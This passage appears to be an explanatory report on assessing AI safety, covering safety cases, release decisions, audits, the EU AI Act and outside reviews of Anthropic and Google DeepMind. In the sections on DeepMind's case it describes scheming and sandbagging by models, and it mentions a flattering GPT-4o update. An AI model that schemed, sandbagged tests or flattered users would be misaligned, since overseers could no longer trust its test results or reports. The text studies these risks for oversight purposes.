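The school-bus rule guards against a rare but severe harm, and Waymo's injury record contains almost no evidence about it. Few of the 271.3 million miles involved passing a bus that was letting children off. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Bot Mutiny found no report of an injured child, but even if all 24 passes were free of collisions, the true collision rate could be as high as 12% per pass, by the formula for a clean test. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 24 passes would have only about a 2% chance of producing a collision.

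Waymo points out that its cars' sensors kept working as they passed the buses, so a car might have braked for a child. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 partly supports this, but also shows that braking may not prevent a collision. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, which can hide a child much as a large bus can. By Waymo's account, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. She suffered minor injuries.

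On the other side, taking the cars off the road would return many of their passengers to human drivers, who have more injury crashes and also illegally pass school buses. Breaking one rule does not cancel the cars' 82% reduction in injury crashes. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the head of an association of state highway-safety offices complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

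These arguments conflict less than they seem to because their baselines differ. The fleet appears to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would, but every illegal pass adds danger for almost no benefit compared with software that waits for the bus. The low injury rate is a good reason to keep the cars in service while the fault is repaired, but it does not make the fault acceptable.

The choice becomes harder if repairs keep failing and the only remedy is the halt the district requested, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Suppose Austin's share of Waymo's weekly miles matches its share of the total, the cars drive evenly through the week, and human drivers would replace them. By Waymo's figures, the halt would then cause about 7 additional injury crashes in a school year of 36 weeks. If violations continued at the pace of that autumn, it would prevent about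 48 illegal passes. If all injuries count equally, the halt would be worthwhile only if at least 1 pass in 7 injured a child. If only serious injuries and deaths count, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100. Twenty-four passes without a collision are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 7, but not 1 in 100.

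## Safety cases and the decision to release

A city deciding whether to keep Waymo's cars on its streets must weigh a low injury rate against a broken rule and a repair that may have failed, and no formula combines these into a decision. The maker of the medicine assistant has a similar problem if the assistant passes its dose test but does badly in a trial with people. In several industries, engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the idea for advanced AI, and some AI companies now write safety cases or similar documents about their own models.

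### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant gives an excessive dose in at most 1 in 1,000 answers about doses". Evidence establishes facts, such as the grades of 2,995 test answers. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument is that the test questions were a random sample of those the public asks, and that an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of answering them all without a failure.

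A claim also needs a context, which states where it applies, and it usually depends on assumptions that the argument does not prove. The dose claim, for example, assumes that the assistant treats real questions the same way it treats test questions. If it doesn't, the claim can be false even if the assessor graded every answer correctly.

The claim at the top of a safety case has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it name the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. The claim that "the assistant is safe" can't be tested, because it specifies none of these.

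Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They may also mark defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a step holds. A reviewer can then see which claims depend on a doubtful piece of evidence.

A safety case can include both test results and outcome data. Lee and colleagues list experiments, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and data from real use among the kinds of evidence it can contain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That use provided a modest amount of outcome data, but it could not have justified the original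 release because it came afterwards.

A safety case is a method of argument and does not measure anything. Arranging evidence in a diagram does not change its strength. A conclusion that depends on several claims can be less certain than any one of them. If it requires five claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using data from a running system to update confidence in each part of the system's safety argument. It cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data.

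### Regulators set goals and operators justify their methods

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They became a legal requirement for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Industries including defence, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them.

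These industries use safety cases as part of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator requires the operator to control a risk, such as an explosion, and the operator has to explain why its pipes, alarms and procedures do so. A prescriptive rule might instead specify the thickness of a pipe, which an inspector would measure. Goal-setting regulation suits technologies that differ from site to site or change faster than a regulator can write rules, but the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

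In Britain the usual goal is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so it may have to do more than meet a tolerance. For example, the medicine assistant is allowed to add 10 injuries a year, and excessive doses cause only 2. Its maker would still have to display the leaflet's own text if that were a cheap way to prevent most of the injuries from excessive doses.

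### A safety case for the medicine assistant

Suppose the maker has completed its dose test and its trial with people, and wants to release the assistant to everyone. The top claim might be "Over the next year, this version of the assistant will add at most 10 injuries among the 2,000,000 members of the public who ask it about medicines, with no pharmacist checking its answers." Three claims support it, one for each hazard the maker has identified.

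| Supporting claim | Evidence and argument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive doses add at most 2 injuries a year | The assistant gave no excessive dose in 2,995 random trials. This bounds the total at 100 excessive doses a year, and about 2% of excessive doses injure someone. | Supported, if the 2% is right |
| Delayed care adds at most 8 injuries a year | In a trial with 2,200 people in each group, wrong decisions to wait rose from 5% without the assistant to 7% with it. This may mean about 100 injuries a year. | Not supported |
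| Misuse adds no injuries | The maker has no evidence. | Not supported |

The dose requirement is well supported for the public as a whole. The test included only about 150 questions about children, too few to support a separate claim for them at the same tolerance.

The claim about delayed care is much weaker. Allowing for chance, the trial is consistent with a rise in wrong decisions of 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. If 1 wrong decision in 400 leads to an injury, that rise would add 30 to 170 injuries a year, and even the lowest figure is well above 8. The maker could fairly object that nobody has measured the 1 in 400 rate for people who use the assistant. That is a reason not to treat the 100 injuries as a fact, but it is no reason to believe that the number is 8.

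The top claim therefore fails, although the assistant passed the only numerical requirement its maker had set.

### Restricting the use

The maker might propose a pilot with 5% of the public. Among 100,000 users, the assistant would cause about 5 injuries through delayed care, so the total would be within the tolerance of 10. But the pilot would only limit the scale of the harm, and each user would face the same risk as before. Srivastava's R-BED method doesn't allow this kind of restriction when the evidence on a serious harm is missing or unfavourable. The restriction must name a tested control that stops the harm from reaching people and works independently of the model's own judgement.

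A better restriction would prevent the events that lead to the injury. The maker could add a separate filter that sends anyone who mentions symptoms to a nurse. For all other questions, ordinary software could display passages from the official leaflet, so that the language model only chose which passages to show and could no longer write a reassuring message of its own. Misuse would also matter less, because the leaflet is already public.

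The maker now has to prove that the filter catches at least 92% of the questions that would have led to an injury, because the trial suggested 100 injuries a year from delayed care and the claim allows 8. Catching all of 36 such questions would show this with 95% confidence, by the formula for a clean test. If the true number of injuries were 170, the filter would have to catch about 95%, and the maker would need 63 questions without a miss. A trial to show that the unrestricted assistant stayed within the tolerance would have needed about 64,000 people in each group.

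The 36 questions must resemble the dangerous ones that people ask. The maker could take them from telephone helpline records, using the opening words of callers who turned out to be seriously ill. Some of these callers will have mentioned no symptoms. For example, a man with chest pain might ask only whether he can take a second painkiller. If more than 8% of dangerous questions mention no symptoms, a filter that looks for symptoms can't do what the claim requires, and the assistant would have to ask every user about symptoms before answering.

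A restriction also changes the configured system, so the maker has to repeat the dose test. The first test examined answers that the language model wrote, but the restricted assistant displays passages instead, and it might choose the adult passage for a question about a child. The nurses would need enough time for the extra calls, and people with harmless questions would lose some of the help the original assistant gave them. The health authority has to weigh that loss when it decides whether the restricted version is worth having.

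Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this general approach. They consider it infeasible to understand an AI model's internals well enough to be confident that it will almost never fail, so they would guard it with simpler, better-understood systems and make the safety argument rely as little as possible on the model. They acknowledge that a guard often needs its own AI to perceive what is happening. The symptom filter has this weakness, because recognising symptoms in misspelt, half-finished sentences probably requires a language model too.

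### What monitoring would refute

A safety case should state which later observations would show that it is wrong. Counting injuries is too slow a test for the medicine assistant, because detecting 10 extra injuries a year would take decades. The maker therefore has to monitor the supporting claims and the assumptions separately.

To check the dose claim, the maker could grade 1,000 random dose answers a month and withdraw support for the claim if it found five or more excessive doses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, this would cause a false alarm in about 0.4% of months, or about a 4% chance of one in a year. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the check would detect it within the month about 97% of the time. To check the filter, the maker could regularly plant questions from fictional patients with serious symptoms, and have doctors read a sample of the real questions that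 the filter let through.

The case also depends on people asking no more than 2,000,000 questions a year. If use doubled while the failure rates stayed the same, injuries could rise from the permitted 10 to 20, even though every test result was still correct. An injury from a hazard missing from the case, such as an out-of-date dose in a leaflet passage, would be evidence against the maker's hazard analysis as well as the assistant.

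### How AI developers and AISI use safety cases

AISI has mostly published examples and templates for others to adapt. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how a developer could argue that a system lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. If the argument succeeds, the developer does not have to show that the system would refuse to help. An inability argument is useful only while the system lacks the ability, and models have become very capable at hacking. For systems that do have dangerous abilities, AISI has published an example safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse. AISI warns that such a case may need continuous revision as people discover new ways round the safeguards, or as other steps in an attack become easier.

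In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its leading models. The top claim was that the model, in its intended deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The accompanying text dealt more narrowly with scheming, in which a model pursues such goals covertly. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and some awareness of its own situation, and used tests on related tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

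Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the case as unusually explicit but found weaknesses at nearly every level. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the system was the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and human supervisors. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The case also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

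They also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could escape detection with little skill. They do show that ordinary supervision can let through a single change that does enormous damage. The safety case had assumed that such supervision would stop all but the most skilled humans.

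Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. The company's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), does give safety cases a part in release decisions. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company supplements its risk assessment with a safety case, and an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model externally.

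The framework allows this body to consider which other models are already available. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model has similar abilities and weak safeguards. This comparison with a baseline may be correct for a single release. But if every company used the others' models as its baseline, each could judge its own contribution small while the total risk grew.

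Anthropic calls its equivalent documents Risk Reports. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes reports on the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). A month and a half later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) set out a new argument for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, based partly on experience with earlier models.

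In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The revision shows that incidents outside a laboratory's planned tests can change the conclusion of a published safety argument. However, because the estimate is given in words rather than numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much it rose or how many more incidents would raise it again.

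None of these cases could contain a calculation like the one for the medicine assistant. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. For catastrophes that have never happened, a safety case depends much more on the quality of its reasoning, which reviewers can disagree about. METR, for instance, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

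### The objection that these cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. In much of the work on advanced AI, people start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to release. In their view, the developer's argument then amounts to having found nothing wrong with the model at the time of release.

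They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers do test engines, for example by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. Test flights without a crash would not be enough. The comparison is strongest for rare failures, because a dangerous failure rate remains plausible even after a long series of tests with no failures.

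Timing also affects which remedies are still practical. If the maker of the medicine assistant had started its safety case at the design stage, it might have asked what would happen when someone with a serious infection received a correct answer, and could then have built the product around leaflet passages and referrals. A maker that discovers the problem a week before launch has to delay, restrict the product or find a reason to discount the trial, and its managers will be under pressure to choose the last.

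An AI developer that starts early will still know less about its product than an engine maker does. Engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design, but nobody can predict a language model's answer to a question about a fever from the model's design. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Starting early gives the developer more choices and evidence about them, but it cannot replace tests of the finished system.

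The criticism also applies less to some recent work. Anthropic's update on Claude Mythos Preview includes evidence from monitoring the model's training. Under its framework, Google DeepMind applies safeguards during training and assesses risk throughout development, although it requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, which covers development, release and later use, using evidence from existing research, but nobody has yet used it to decide whether to release a real model.

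### Older objections and the replies to them

Critics had raised several other objections to safety cases long before AI developers adopted them. Nancy Leveson, the software-safety engineer, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook the rest. The maker of the medicine assistant, for example, could document its dose tests at length and never examine delayed care.

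Leveson's remedy is to have people try to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues adopted it. They wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. They also recommend that reviewers list the possible routes to harm before reading the developer's own list, so that it does not limit their thinking. This answers the objection well if the reviewers have enough time and information. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, and they still lacked a description of the system the case covered.

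Another danger is "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and they left about 40% of the hazards on their list open.

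Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They would instead keep the safety case tied to a hazard log, which records each hazard and the action taken on it. A log helps only if unresolved hazards have consequences. The Nimrod's hazards were already listed, so a rule blocking approval until they were resolved might have helped more than a better list.

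There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Offshore operators in Britain began writing them after Piper Alpha, but the industry got a new regulator and changed many of its practices at about the same time. A before-and-after comparison therefore could not show how much of any improvement came from the safety cases. Regulators cannot easily run a randomised trial either, because major accidents are too rare.

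Supporters can reply that a safety case has value even if nobody can measure its effect on accidents, because it exposes gaps that a collection of test results would hide. The table for the medicine assistant, for example, shows that two of the three claims have no support. But this reply justifies only safety cases that people write honestly and others examine closely. Feakins and colleagues add that AI developers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and that this reasoning fails if the developers leave out those industries' methods.

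### Deciding whether to release

A safety case informs the release decision, but someone still has to make it. Srivastava's R-BED lists five possible decisions and gives rules for choosing among them. The rules are untested but more definite than most company policies. They might apply to the medicine assistant as follows.

| Decision | Situation in which it would fit |
|---|---|
| **Deploy** | Evidence supports every claim about serious injury. |
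| **Restrict** | The claim about delayed care lacks support, but a tested filter keeps people with symptoms away from the assistant. |
| **Escalate** | Most of the expected injuries would affect children, and the manager in charge has no authority to accept that. |
| **Remediate** | The filter misses too many planted questions, so the maker must repair it and have someone independent retest it. |
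| **Stop** | Doctors confirm an injury by a route that the safety case had treated as blocked. |

R-BED's most important rule is that a system cannot be fully deployed while evidence about a serious or irreversible harm is missing or inconclusive. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. None of 25 attempts to force a refund above the limit succeeded, but the true success rate could still plausibly have been as high as 13.7%, above the 10% tolerance, so the safety claim remained unresolved. After the company added an independent check on its server, none of 60 attempts succeeded, which lowered the highest plausible rate to 6%.

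Even then, the agent received only restricted approval, for 5% of support tickets over 30 days. The company had absolutely prohibited unauthorised refunds and had no evidence yet from real use. Some evidence can come only from use, so requiring all of it before release would block every new system. A restricted release solves this problem if a tested control protects people while the company collects the evidence.

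The rule could still leave people worse off if the original assistant prevented more injuries than it caused and the rule kept it off the market until every doubt was resolved. The top claim concerns added injuries, so the safety case should also include evidence of injuries prevented. The maker has an obvious interest in finding prevented injuries, so it would have to measure them as carefully as the harm.

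R-BED also requires a named person to approve the release, and the approval must have an expiry date. For serious harms, this person cannot be the one who ran the evaluation or is responsible for the business. The record must include either an upper bound on the remaining risk or a statement that nobody can estimate it. Insurance does not count as a reduction in harm, because compensation does not undo an injury.

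### When to reopen the decision

A release decision relies on evidence about one system at one time. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that humans manage. AI systems can change faster than people can revise the argument, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. For example, if the maker of the medicine assistant used a language model to grade its dose test, a change to the grading model could affect the safety case even if the assistant stayed the same.

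One response is to give each approval an expiry date. In R-BED, an approval cannot outlast the evidence it depends on, and the suggested maximum for the most dangerous uses is 90 days. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example about an invented company, RobotCorp, whose safety case covers three months. If RobotCorp moves to a new version of the underlying model, its system may no longer merge its work until the company revalidates the case. Both periods are judgements, and no data show that 90 days is better than 60 or 120.

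Safety evidence becomes outdated more because the system changes than because time passes, and a change may invalidate only some of it. Suppose the maker replaces the language model in the restricted medicine assistant. The dose test no longer supports its claim, because it depended on how the old model chose passages. The filter test remains valid if the filter is separate. If the maker changes only the filter, the dose test remains valid and the filter test no longer supports its claim. Under R-BED, a claim returns to unresolved when its evidence becomes invalid, and whoever approved the release has to look at it again. After a smaller change that calls for a retest, the maker may continue the existing use until a stated deadline but may not expand it.

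If another company owns the model, which Lee and colleagues note is common, the maker may not know when it changes. The medicine assistant's maker could require a fixed version in its contract, and it could ask the model the same few hundred questions every day to check for unexpected differences.

Google DeepMind's framework has a narrower trigger for reassessment. After a model's first release, the company repeats its full assessment of critical capabilities if a later version has meaningfully greater capabilities and these could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This is sensible for the severe risks that the framework covers, since a more capable model may be better at helping with an attack. It would be a poor rule for the medicine assistant, because an update can cause harm without adding capabilities. The update that made GPT-4o flattering changed its manner more than its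 abilities, and a similar update could make the assistant much more reassuring to people who are seriously ill. The assistant's maker should reopen the safety case after any change in how the assistant talks to users.

New evidence can also be a reason to revisit a release decision when the system has not changed. R-BED suggests stopping a system after any completed harm of a serious kind, pending a review. Applied literally, this would stop the medicine assistant after its first injury, although the responsible body has agreed to accept up to 10 a year. The maker could instead stop the system immediately only after an injury that contradicts the safety case, such as one to a person whose symptoms the filter should have caught. For injuries expected under the safety case, the maker could set a number that triggers a review.

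The maker should agree these triggers and a plan for withdrawal with the health authority before release. When the assistant is switched off, some users will take their questions to a general chatbot with no filter, so the plan should include directing users to a pharmacist or nurse. It should also state what evidence the maker would need before switching the assistant back on.

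## Audits, certificates and standards

The maker of the medicine assistant runs the tests, pays for the trial and writes the safety case, so a health authority that has only these documents must take the maker's word for most of what it reads. The authority can check through an audit, in which someone other than those who built the system examines the system or its maker against stated criteria. Auditors can examine very different things, and a company that advertises its system as "audited" may not say what the auditors examined.

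| What the auditor examines | What a clean opinion would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker's procedures** | The maker assesses risks, keeps records and retests after updates | Whether the assistant's answers are safe |
| **The system's behaviour** | The tested version gives an excessive dose in at most 1 answer in 1,000 | Whether later versions do, and whether correct answers injure people |
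| **The effects on people** | Last year's users suffered no detectable increase in the injuries that the auditor counted | Increases too small to detect, other kinds of harm, and next year's users |
| **Published safety claims** | The maker's evidence supports what it told the public | Whether the maker's claims cover the most serious dangers |

Auditors could give clean opinions on the maker's procedures, the assistant's behaviour and the maker's published claims even if the assistant injured about 102 people a year. This could happen if the maker followed its own rules and limited its public claims to doses, and the assistant passed the dose test. An audit of effects has the best chance of finding the injuries, but it needs a baseline and about a year of linked medical records, whereas an auditor can examine procedures and behaviour before release.

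### Certifying the maker and testing the product

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers procedures. It is a management-system standard, which describes how an organisation should run its work. The organisation adopts an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses the risks, decides how to treat them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An outside body can then certify that the organisation does this. A product requirement, such as the assistant's limit on excessive doses, applies instead to the system itself.

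| | ISO/IEC 42001 | The dose requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | The maker | One version of the assistant |
| **What the auditor looks at** | Policies, risk assessments, records and staff | Answers to 2,995 dose questions |
| **Example of a failure** | Nobody reviewed the risk assessment after an update | The upper confidence bound is above 1 in 1,000 |
| **How long the result lasts** | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Until the assistant changes |

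ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate. A maker that decided through proper procedures to tolerate an assistant giving an excessive dose in 1 answer in 50 could keep its certificate, although the assistant would fail the dose test badly. A two-person company with no written policy would not get a certificate even if its assistant passed the test.

The certificate is still useful to a buyer because a dose test covers only one version, and the maker's procedures are the best available evidence of whether the maker will test the next one. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) call ISO/IEC 42001 certification the strongest available sign that a company has taken proper care, but add that it does not supply the technical evidence that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

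### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets a law's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider |
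| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, often an outside body |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and takes legal responsibility for it. Self-assessment is not an audit, because nobody outside the company has to examine a credit-scoring system, for example, before a bank uses it. It is quick, and the people who do it know the system well, but they also want to sell it. National authorities could catch a false declaration, but usually only after the system was on the market.

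The rules for the medicine assistant depend largely on what its maker says it is for. If the maker offers it for advice on an individual's treatment, EU law would probably treat it as a medical device and require an outside body to assess it. If the maker offers only general information about medicines, the assistant might fall outside the high-risk rules. The auditor should therefore compare the official description with what people actually ask the assistant.

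Harmonised standards are supposed to supply details that the Act leaves out, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. The presumption makes it easier to show compliance, but it isn't evidence about harms that the standard omits.

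Providers could not yet use this presumption in spring 2026, when Cilla Ugarte and colleagues described the state of the standards. The most advanced standard, prEN 18286 on quality management, was a draft open for public comment and had not yet been cited in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 was already in use, but certification to it creates no presumption under the Act.

The Act originally required the listed uses to comply from 2 August 2026 and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates because the standards were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both supported new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Many guides give the older dates, so providers should check the law's current text.

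The Act also covers systems that comply with it but are still dangerous. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds such a system must require the company responsible to deal with the risk. If the medicine assistant came under the high-risk rules and hospital records showed that it was delaying care, the authority could act even if every certificate was in order.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

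*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job candidates have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates about the software at least 10 business days before using it, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Penalties start at $500.

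The main result of the audit is an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and invites 320 of the men and 240 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 32% and 24%, so the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75. A long-standing American guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer that published the 0.75 ratio would comply with the audit requirement.

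The ratio can reveal that a tool treats groups differently, but it does not measure harm to applicants. The employer could change the numbers of invitations in two ways:

| | Men invited | Women invited | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original result** | 320 | 240 | 0.75 |
| **Invite fewer men** | 240 | 240 | 1.00 |
| **Halve all invitations** | 160 | 120 | 0.75 |

Inviting 80 fewer men makes the ratio perfect without giving any more women an interview. Halving all invitations leaves the ratio unchanged, although 280 people lose an interview. To measure harm, an assessor would need to know which rejected applicants could have done the job, whether a human recruiter would have invited them, and how losing the chance affected them.

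A tool that judges everyone badly can also have a ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a journalist who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. *Null Compliance* notes that the audits measure differences only by race and gender. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a claim that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the New York law would not have to compare applicants by age.

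*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may have ignored the law, judged its software exempt or used no such software, and outsiders cannot tell which.

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the agency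 also handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes.

The comptroller's findings suggest that the city missed violations that a more careful reviewer could find from the outside. These findings are about enforcement and the counts in *Null Compliance* are about publication, so neither can show whether the law has made hiring fairer.

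### What outside reviewers could see at Anthropic

Outside reviewers of the most advanced AI models often examine published safety claims. METR, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, has done so under widely varying terms. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Terms can differ widely even within a month, as two publications from autumn 2026 show.

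| | Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| **Anthropic's power over publication** | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact any non-public information |
| **Redactions** | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

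Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on the review but did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

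Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

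The November assessment tested a claim in Anthropic's August Risk Report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public sentence was not false, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the factor was well below 2.

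Anthropic uses an early warning threshold to decide when the risks from AI-driven research need more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had also criticised the corresponding section of the February report. It published that original review alongside an updated one covering Anthropic's planned changes.

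Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning about research speed because of redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic described these as protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing such details could speed up the development that worries METR. METR was free to say which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words as quoted by Brinsa. A government institute bound by secrecy could examine the same evidence and say publicly whether it agreed.

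### Checking companies against their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has companies design and publish their own practices for managing severe risks, and public bodies can then check the companies' claims. A company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this approach suits a technology that changes quickly. If lawmakers write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, but if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

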